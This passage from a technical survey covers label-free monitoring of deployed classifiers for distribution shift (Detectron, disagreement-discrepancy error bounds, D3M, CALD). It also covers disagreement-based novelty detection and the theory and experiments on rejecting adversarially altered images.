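Detectron's advantage was clearest on the tissue slides with ten inputs. On the photographs, its lead at 10 and 20 inputs was within the standard error of about five percentage points. No one baseline was the strongest in every test. One baseline trains a distinguisher on half of the batch and tests it on the other half, which is hard when a batch of ten leaves five inputs for each. On the heart data, this baseline did almost as well as Detectron at 50 inputs.

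The results on photographs also give some support for rejecting individual inputs when classifiers disagree. As the ensemble grew, h became more accurate on the inputs where every member agreed with it, so the inputs where some member disagreed were often ones that h had mislabelled.

### Flexible networks can disagree about anything

A large network can memorise, so it can fit all the training data and still disagree with h on any batch, shifted or not. The existence of such a network is therefore not evidence of a shift. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained g for long enough, φ approached 100% on both the old and the new photographs, and the test could no longer distinguish them.

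They reply that only the relative rate of disagreement matters. On an unfamiliar batch, g can learn a pattern that separates the batch from the training data, and disagree there without affecting its other predictions. A familiar batch has no such pattern, so g must memorise individual inputs, which takes longer and tends to make g less accurate on the rest of P. With batches of 100 photographs, the gap between the disagreement rates on unfamiliar and familiar batches was widest after about 50 training steps, though ten steps were enough for nearly perfect detection. They suggest stopping when g disagrees on about half of the inputs in a familiar batch.

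This reply works for false alarms, because familiar batches go through the same training. It does not guarantee that the test will detect a harmful shift, since detection now depends on how quickly a particular network learns to disagree.

Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) reran Detectron on the same two image shifts in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, and their results suggest that the training setup matters a great deal. With the usual weight, the disagreement version detected no shifted photograph batches of any size and at most 10% of the tissue batches. The entropy version detected 40% to 60% of the photograph batches but no tissue batches. Their photograph classifiers were only about 61% accurate on familiar images, which may explain part of the difference from the original results.

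One proposed variant uses a generative model to produce the weights of whole classifiers. Fine-tuning pushes this generator towards classifiers that fit the training data but disagree on the batch. The generator can produce only a limited range of classifiers, which makes arbitrary memorisation harder. Its disagreement version detected about half of the photograph batches and 40% to 73% of the tissue batches. Its entropy version detected all the tissue batches with 10 inputs, none with 20 and 24% with 50. A reliable test should improve with more inputs, so these results are probably due to a small number of runs.

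A class that is too small causes the opposite problem. Ginsberg and colleagues draw an example in which the true boundary is a parabola. If the learner considers only straight lines, the lines that fit the training data agree on two shifted clusters, so there is no alarm even if the model is wrong there. Parabolas that fit the training data disagree on the more distant cluster, and more flexible curves disagree on both.

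### From an alarm to a bound on the error rate

An alarm does not indicate how inaccurate the model may have become. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a competing classifier to bound the error rate itself. Let dis(h, g) be the share of inputs on which h and g differ, with the distribution as a subscript. The **disagreement discrepancy** is

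$$\Delta(h,g)=\mathrm{dis}_Q(h,g)-\mathrm{dis}_P(h,g).$$

If g is the target f, disagreement with g is simply error. When h answers every input, it follows that

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)=\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\Delta(h,f).$$

Nobody can calculate the last term without labels from Q. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic g to make Δ(h, g) as large as possible, and assume that Δ(h, f) is no larger. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate under Q is then at most

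$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_P(h)+\widehat\Delta(h,g)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}},$$

where hats mark measurements on n_P held-out labelled inputs from P and n_Q unlabelled inputs from Q.

Suppose h mislabels 5% of the inputs from P, and the critic differs from h on 3% of P and 30% of Q. The discrepancy is 27%, so the first two terms add up to 32%. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 test inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in their experiments, it would add almost 19 points.

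The critics are linear classifiers that use h's internal features or its final class scores. If f were such a classifier and training always found the best critic, the assumption would hold. Rejectron's error bound relies on the same reasoning. The assumption can also hold for a more complicated f, as long as some linear critic has at least as large a discrepancy, but checking this requires labels from Q. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. They defend it by arguing that, in natural settings, f is not chosen to make h fail. That defence is weaker when an adversary selects inputs because h mislabels them.

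They also identify a case in which the assumption is likely to fail. Some training methods adjust a network's features until training and test inputs look alike. If a critic had a large discrepancy, we could tell these inputs apart by guessing "test" wherever the critic differs from h. On an equal mixture of P and Q, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. Features that look alike under P and Q therefore rule out critics with a large discrepancy, whether or not h is accurate on Q.

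Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. Without adversarially trained features, the version based on class scores held in 98.9% of cases and was off by 15 percentage points on average. The version based on internal features always held but was off by 28 points. Four methods that estimate the error rate from the model's confidence were off by only 7 to 11 points on average, but they underestimated it in at least 70% of cases. With adversarially trained features, the class-score version held in only 75% of cases. These results make the assumption plausible for natural changes in images, but they can't show that it will hold for the next shift.

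### When the training loss favours the wrong critic

Gradient descent can't maximise a count of disagreements directly, because the count changes in jumps. Both methods therefore minimise a smooth substitute, or surrogate. In place of the disagreement cross-entropy, Rosenfeld and Garg use

$$\log\!\left(1+\exp\!\left(s_{h(x)}-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq h(x)}s_c\right)\right),$$

up to a constant factor, where s_c is the critic's score for label c.

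A surrogate is **Bayes consistent** if minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, also maximises the true discrepancy. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that neither surrogate has this property when there are more than two labels.

A short calculation for the disagreement cross-entropy shows the problem. Suppose there are ten labels, the loss gives P and Q equal weight, and a certain input is twice as common under Q as under P. A critic that differs from h on this input gains twice as much disagreement on Q as it adds on P, so the best critic differs. For the surrogate, the input contributes

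$$-\log q_{h(x)}-\frac{2}{9}\sum_{c\neq h(x)}\log q_c ,$$

up to a constant factor. This is lowest when h's label has probability 1/3 and each of the other nine has probability 2/27, or about 7%. The most probable label is still h's, so the critic agrees with h.

The same thing happens for every input that is more common under Q than under P, but less than nine times as common. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss with ten labels, the same failure provably occurs when the input is up to 1.8 times as common. Either way, the method can underestimate the largest possible discrepancy, so the error bound may be too low.

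Marchant and colleagues propose a different disagreement loss,

$$-\log\big(1-q_{h(x)}\big),$$

which lowers the probability of h's label and ignores how the critic divides the rest. They state that it is consistent for any number of labels, but this seems to need a further condition. In the same example, the new loss also reaches its minimum when h's label has probability 1/3. A critic that spread the other 2/3 evenly over nine labels would still agree with h. The problem disappears if the critic puts most of the remaining probability on one label, or if any probability below one half for h's label counts as disagreement.

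The new loss did better in experiments. Over 130 combinations of shifts and models, it found a larger discrepancy than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of cases. When an attacker altered half of the test inputs to make the bound fail, the new loss found the largest discrepancy of the three losses every time. Even so, the bounds from the old and new losses failed more often than their guarantee allowed when δ was small.

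With two labels, the three losses are equivalent, so Detectron's results on tissue slides and heart disease are unaffected. Marchant and colleagues reran the heart disease test with the original five severity levels. The new loss raised Detectron's score from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### D3M: monitoring without retraining

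Detectron needs the training data and several rounds of training for every batch it checks. A hospital may not be allowed to keep the training patients' records next to the model, and a small device may be unable to retrain a network. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a monitor called D3M for such cases. It gives the network a Bayesian last layer, which outputs a probability distribution over class scores where an ordinary layer outputs one set of scores. The procedure has three stages:

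1. **Train.** Fit the network and its last layer to the labelled data. The average prediction serves as the model in use.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a held-out batch from P and draw many random sets of scores for it. Turn each set into labels, measure how often these differ from the model's own labels, and record the highest disagreement rate. Repeat this for many batches.
3. **Deploy.** Do the same with a new batch, and raise an alarm if its highest disagreement rate exceeds a chosen percentile of the recorded ones.

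The last stage only requires running the network forward and drawing random numbers. But randomness in the last layer alone produces little variety, and most of the drawn scores favour the same label as the model, so D3M also draws each label at random from the predicted probabilities. The disagreement it measures therefore partly reflects low confidence. If every draw gave the model's label a probability of 70%, the sampled labels would still differ from it 30% of the time, even though no draw favoured another label.

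D3M detected 40%, 45% and 74% of the photograph batches with 10, 20 and 50 inputs, and 89%, 93% and 99% of the tissue batches. On heart disease it detected 38%, 25% and 69%, and results varied widely between runs. These rates are close to those of Detectron's disagreement version, but D3M was permitted a false-alarm rate of 10%, which made detection easier. The figures for the other methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%.

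One test of D3M used hospital records and a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When the model was trained on data from before 2018, it remained about equally accurate in later years, so the changes over time were harmless, and D3M raised few alarms. When the training patients were aged 18 to 52 and the test batches included more and more patients from other age groups, accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods.

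The theory covers an idealised D3M that can search all accurate classifiers. Given enough data, this version keeps false alarms near the chosen rate if none of these classifiers disagrees with the model more often on Q than on P. Another result, meant to connect disagreement with a loss of accuracy, never applies when P and Q differ. It requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between P and Q, but the rate can rise by at most the distance itself. An alarm from D3M is therefore evidence that the labels are in doubt, but the model may still be right.

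### CALD: monitoring models that nobody trains for the task

TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks for tabular data, trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. The user supplies a labelled table and some new rows, and the network predicts the new rows' labels without changing its weights. A monitor therefore has no task-specific training run to repeat with a disagreement loss.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed a monitor for these models called CALD. It sets aside some labelled rows from P as an anchor, then trains only the network's final part, the decoder, for 50 steps to predict the anchor's labels while disagreeing with the network's original predictions on the new batch. CALD measures how much this disagreement interferes with the anchor, whereas Detectron measures how much disagreement it can produce. If the batch is familiar, the two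 aims conflict and the loss on the anchor stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the decoder can achieve both and the anchor loss falls, so CALD raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

CALD compares this loss with the results for K batches from P. If the user fixes all settings in advance, the false-alarm rate when Q equals P is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen level. With α = 5% and K = 50, that is about 7%. This guarantee doesn't cover the main experiments, because they used a learning rate chosen for each dataset using known shifted data. A fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average.

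The experiments used batches of 128 rows from 14 datasets, seven with harmful shifts and seven without. A shift counted as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table averages the alarm rates over each group of datasets and includes two of the 15 baselines.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
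| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 76% | 36% |

CALD with TabICL has the best combination of the four, but it is only modestly better than the simple confidence score. It did best on a dataset of adult incomes, where the model was 9.4 points more accurate after the shift. CALD never raised an alarm there, while 12 of the 15 baselines always did. On a bank marketing dataset, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, CALD raised an alarm at least 98% of the time.

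A theorem shows that the anchor loss is lower for unfamiliar batches if the shift is severe enough. The researchers checked the theorem's condition on ten benchmarks, and none satisfied it. They also explain why false alarms on harmless shifts are hard to avoid. The anchor loss can respond to any change in the inputs, such as one group of easily classified customers replacing another, but the model's accuracy changes only if the inputs it mislabels become more or less common.

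## Flagging single inputs with neural networks, and what attacks showed

Refusing individual inputs requires a score for each one, which an alarm about a whole batch does not provide. Disagreement between networks can supply that score. Such scores work moderately well on inputs that are merely unfamiliar, such as photographs of an animal missing from the training data, but they have done much worse on inputs that someone has altered to get past them.

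### Three ways to make networks disagree

The simplest method is to train several networks on the same labelled data, each from a different random start. They all fit the training data and can differ on other inputs, but the training does nothing to make them differ, and they often make the same confident prediction on an unfamiliar input. Two other methods use unlabelled inputs to make the networks disagree.

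Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, use one network with two output layers, or heads, that share the same internal features. After ordinary training, they alternate between two steps. One step trains both heads to label the training images correctly. The other adds unlabelled images and trains the first head to spread its probability evenly over all labels there, and the second to put it all on one label. If p₁ and p₂ are the two heads' probabilities and H is the entropy, which is highest for an even spread, this step increases

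$$d(x)=H(p_1(x))-H(p_2(x))$$

until its average over the unlabelled images reaches 1.2. The heads can easily differ on foreign images. On familiar ones, similar training images hold both heads to the same answer. The score of an image is the sum of the absolute differences between the heads' probabilities, which lies between 0 and 2, and a threshold of 1 separates the two groups well.

In one test, the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the foreign ones came from another photograph collection. The two heads scored 0.996, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier ensemble of five networks scored 0.962, and a single network's highest class probability scored 0.716. The conditions were favourable, because the unlabelled images were also the test images, and Yu and Aizawa chose their settings using 1,000 images from each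 collection, knowing which collection each image came from. In a similar test, the detection error was 0.7% when half of the unlabelled images were foreign, and 3.8% when 500 of the 9,500 were. The extra training also lowered the network's accuracy on familiar images by 5%. A developer can avoid this loss by using the original network to assign labels.

Foreign photographs from a different collection are fairly easy to spot. X-rays of a new disease look much more like X-rays of known ones. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, designed a method for such cases. A hospital could run it at the end of each week on the unlabelled scans it has collected:

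1. Start with a network that already labels familiar inputs well.
2. Give every input in the unlabelled batch the same label, add the batch to the correctly labelled training data, and continue training.
3. Stop when accuracy on held-out familiar inputs is at its highest.
4. Repeat with a different label for each member of the ensemble.

An input's score is the average distance between the probabilities that each pair of networks gives it.

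Suppose three networks receive the same batch of pictures, all labelled "cat" for the first network, "dog" for the second and "horse" for the third. The batch contains pictures of a new kind of animal and pictures of deer, which are familiar. No example in the labelled training data contradicts the labels given to the new animal, so each network soon learns the label it received, and the networks disagree. As with Detectron, each network can learn the wrong label for the deer only by memorising individual pictures, which takes longer. If training stops in time, all three networks still label the deer correctly. Otherwise they disagree about the deer too, and the ensemble flags both familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

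Țifrea and colleagues prove that a good stopping time exists for a two-layer network if the data form well-separated clusters of similar size and few points in each cluster have wrong labels. At that time, the network fits the training data and the arbitrary labels on the new inputs, but not the wrong labels on the familiar ones. Their experiments suggest that the clusters need not be of similar size. Early stopping limits how freely a competing classifier can disagree without contradicting the training data, much as a small VC dimension does in Rejectron's proof.

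### How the three methods compare

To test the methods, Țifrea and colleagues split each collection's classes in half. The networks learned one half, and the other half served as new classes. Half of the images in each unlabelled set belonged to new classes. The table gives the scores on new images of the same kinds, where 0.5 is again chance level. It includes a distinguisher, also trained with early stopping.

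| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Two heads | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Distinguisher | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Regularized disagreement | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The two heads did worse than an independent ensemble on all three, even though they had used known examples of the new classes to choose their settings. They scored 0.97 or more when the foreign images came from a different collection. Regularized disagreement was the best of the four on every split but still unreliable. To catch 95% of the images from new CIFAR-10 classes, it also had to flag 43% of the familiar images, compared with 61% for the independent ensemble.

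These results are several years old, and newer comparisons don't show a general advantage for disagreement. In *probly*, for example, the advantage of ensembles depended on the task. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, with nine kinds of disturbance. Several methods were good at detecting corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect.

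One of the eight detectors is an ensemble whose members each predict the spacecraft's next state. Its score is the variance of their predictions, which does not depend on the state that actually follows. If an engine weakens while the spacecraft is in a familiar situation, the members can all make the same wrong prediction, and the score stays low. The same problem arises when a target function changes after training. Another detector compares predicted states with actual ones, so it can respond to such a change.

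### Why detecting small alterations is nearly as hard as classifying them

An adversarial input usually differs from an ordinary one by changes too small for a person to notice. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed methods for detecting such inputs and got past all of them, as Goldwasser and colleagues note. These failures do not prove that detection is impossible, but in 2022 Florian Tramèr gave a general argument that there are limits to what it can achieve.

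Suppose an adversary may move each input by at most a distance ε. A selective classifier is robust at x if it accepts x with the correct label and accepts no input within ε of x with a wrong label. Rejecting an altered input does not count as an error. Any such classifier can be turned into one that always answers. Given an input z, the new classifier searches for an input within ε/2 of z that the selective classifier accepts, and returns its label. If the adversary moved x by at most ε/2 to get z, the answer is correct:

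1. The original x is within ε/2 of z and the selective classifier accepts it, so the search finds at least one input.
2. Any input it finds is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, so its label is correct.

The conversion also works in the other direction. A classifier that always answers and is robust to moves of ε/2 can be converted by rejecting every input within ε/2 of one that it labels differently. If the adversary moves x to a point z at most ε away, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so z either gets the same correct label or is rejected.

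Rejection therefore doubles the distance at which a given accuracy is possible, but no more. If a detector is claimed to be 80% robust when each pixel's colour values may change by up to 8 on a scale of 255, then a classifier that always answers must exist with 80% accuracy against changes of up to 4. If nobody has come close to building one, there is reason to doubt the claim. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues note in *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023) that Tramèr's result has mainly been used to cast doubt on published defences in this way.

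The argument has three limits. The search for an accepted input may be infeasible, so a practical detector could exist without a practical classifier to match it. The argument also concerns only small changes to familiar inputs, so it does not apply to a scan of a new disease or to Rejectron's guarantee for arbitrary inputs. Finally, it assumes that the selective classifier is fixed in advance, so it does not cover a learner that examines the unlabelled test inputs before choosing what to reject.

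Palumbo and colleagues found that networks can achieve the doubling in practice. Their rule rejects an image if a quick search finds a slightly different image that the network labels differently. On CIFAR-10, a network without rejection was 47.8% accurate against changes of up to 8. A network trained for changes of up to 4 was 56.4% accurate against those changes without rejection, and equally accurate against changes of up to 8 with rejection. On CIFAR-100, rejection raised accuracy against changes of up to 8 from 18.1% to 30.7%, the same as the accuracy without rejection against changes of up to 4.

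All these figures count rejecting an altered image as a success, however small the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejecting slightly altered images has a drawback. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over. They tested an existing method on handwritten digits whose pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.4. The method did well by the usual measures, with a robust accuracy of 75.5% and only 1.82% of clean images rejected. But for 99.3% of the images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02.

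They also prove how much rejection can help if small changes must receive a correct label. Let α be the share of the distance ε within which a rejection counts as an error. With two labels, a selective classifier can do at least as well against changes of ε as a given ordinary classifier does against changes of

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon,$$

if the rejection zone around the boundary has the best width. For α = 0, this is Tramèr's factor of two. If the classifier may not reject changes of up to half of ε, the comparison is with an ordinary classifier at three quarters of ε. For α = 1, rejection brings no benefit. The theorem is tight, so for some distributions no selective classifier does better.

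### URejectron on traffic signs

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* applied the simplified form of URejectron, which had worked well on handwritten letters, to photographs of ten kinds of German traffic sign. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, trained on 63,000 images, and it labelled 99.63% of held-out images correctly. As before, the system rejected any image that a distinguisher classified as a test image. Half of the images in the test batch were adversarial.

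Against one standard attack, the system worked as intended. The attack lowered the classifier's own accuracy to 3.66%, but the distinguisher could reject the altered images and keep most of the ordinary ones. Two other tests went badly:

- **Altered images got through.** A different standard attack produced images very close to the originals, all of which the classifier mislabelled. The distinguisher accepted many of them, so the error rate was high.
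- **Harmless images did not.** When the ordinary half of the batch consisted of slightly brightened photographs, the distinguisher rejected them all, although the classifier labelled 98.9% of them correctly.

Palumbo and colleagues later tested the same simplified form against an attack designed for it. Its robust accuracy was 72.1% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, it reached 14.5% only at a threshold where the system never rejected anything, and was close to zero at other thresholds.

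### Why the theorems still hold

The rejected bright photographs are the easiest failure to reconcile with the theory. URejectron's guarantee limits rejections only for test inputs drawn from the training distribution P. Brightened photographs come from a different distribution, so the guarantee permits rejecting all of them, though that doesn't make the rejections any less of a problem for a driver. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the traffic sign study, acknowledges that the guarantee permits these rejections, but still treats the result as a warning that small changes can cause trouble for a method designed for arbitrary ones.

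The accepted adversarial images look more like a contradiction, because URejectron is supposed to limit errors for every possible test set. The proof relies on the following conditions, and the experiment met none of them:

- **The search covers pairs of classifiers and continues until no pair scores above ε.** The tested system trained one distinguisher once and used a threshold on its score.
- **The oracle always finds the best pair.** Network training is a local search that may stop at a poor solution, so a failure to separate two groups of images does not show that no network could separate them.
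- **The classifier h fits all the training labels.** The ResNet-18 was 99.9% accurate on its training images, which means that it mislabelled about 63 of them. With the usual weight Λ, even a perfect search would therefore never select the pair made up of h and the target f, and the proof depends on that pair.

The error proof works for any VC dimension d, but the limit on rejections depends on d. At the theorem's tolerance ε\*, both limits equal ε\*, which for n = 63,000 is below 100% only if d is less than about 1,860. A ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million adjustable weights. If we take d to be of the same size, ε\* is about 77, or 7,700%, and a limit on a share of inputs means nothing above 100%. To bring it down to 10%, a developer would need about 80 billion labelled images. (The theorem is for two labels, so this calculation applies to a single question such as "is this a stop sign?".)

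Networks often perform far better than their VC dimension suggests, as they did against the first attack, so the method can work even when the limit is vacuous. But a more faithful implementation might not help. Because large networks can memorise, a perfect search over pairs of them would keep errors below ε by rejecting nearly everything, including ordinary images from P. A practical version has to restrict the search, as early stopping does for ensembles, and the theorem then covers it only if the restricted class is small and still contains the target.

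### Combining test-time learning with rejection

Other defences retrain or adjust a network on the test inputs without rejecting any. Several looked strong until researchers tested them with attacks adapted to take the retraining into account. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* reports that one defence had a robust accuracy of 94.2% on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack and 8% under an adapted one. Another appeared to raise the robust accuracy of existing defences by more than 20 percentage points, but the improvement was less than three points under adapted attacks.

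Palumbo and colleagues combined retraining with rejection. Their 2024 method trains a network to label the training images correctly even after small changes, and to keep its label for each test image the same when that image changes slightly. The network then rejects any image that is too close to one it would label differently.

A theorem motivates this design. Suppose the adversary moves x by up to ε to get z. Assume that the classifier correctly labels the point one third of the way from x to z, and gives the same label to everything within ε/3 of that point. This intermediate point is at most 2ε/3 from z, so the regions of radius ε/3 around the two points share at least one point. If the classifier's label is constant within ε/3 of z, that label is therefore correct. Otherwise, the learner rejects z. If the input is unaltered, x, z and the intermediate point are the same, so the learner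 accepts the input with the correct label.

Rejection helps most when the adversary can make inputs from different classes identical. If the clean inputs are −1 and 1, with different labels, and the adversary can move both to 0, a learner that must answer is wrong about half the time, while one that rejects everything between −1/2 and 1/2 makes no errors. The theorem covers changes three times as large as those covered by the corresponding result without rejection. The error rate is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(d/n) for Rejectron, which has to handle arbitrary inputs. Because the learner sees only z and not the intermediate point, it has to look for a classifier that is stable over a wider region around z, and it may not find one. The error bound is also vacuous for large networks.

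In experiments with changes of up to 8 on the 255-step scale, the method's robust accuracy was 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier networks without rejection or retraining reached 71.1% and 42.7%. This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because rejecting an altered image counts as a success. The method rejected 11.1% of the inputs on CIFAR-10 and 17.1% on CIFAR-100.

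Tests with a smaller network on CIFAR-10 show where the improvement comes from.

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed network, no rejection | 44.8% |
| Fixed network with rejection | 63.4% |
| Full method without rejection | 51.6% |
| Full method without the training term for test images | 72.5% |
| Full method | 73.9% |

Rejection accounts for most of the gain, and training on the test images adds only 1.4 percentage points. On handwritten digits, that training slightly lowered accuracy. The difference between 63.4% and 72.5% probably comes from keeping the final network secret. The defender trains it with new random choices after the adversary has submitted the test images, so the adversary can only prepare them against substitute networks. Rejectron's guarantee doesn't require this secrecy, since its adversary knows h and the learner's code.

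The method needs a new training run for every batch, which takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary training against adversarial images. Palumbo and colleagues recommend batches about as large as the training set, so the method is unsuitable for systems that have to answer quickly. The defence is also hard to evaluate, because a serious attack has to repeat the training several times. The measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack. With the smaller network, accuracy was 85.3% under an attack that took the retraining into account but ignored the rejection rule, and 73.9% under one that considered both. A stronger attack could lower accuracy further.
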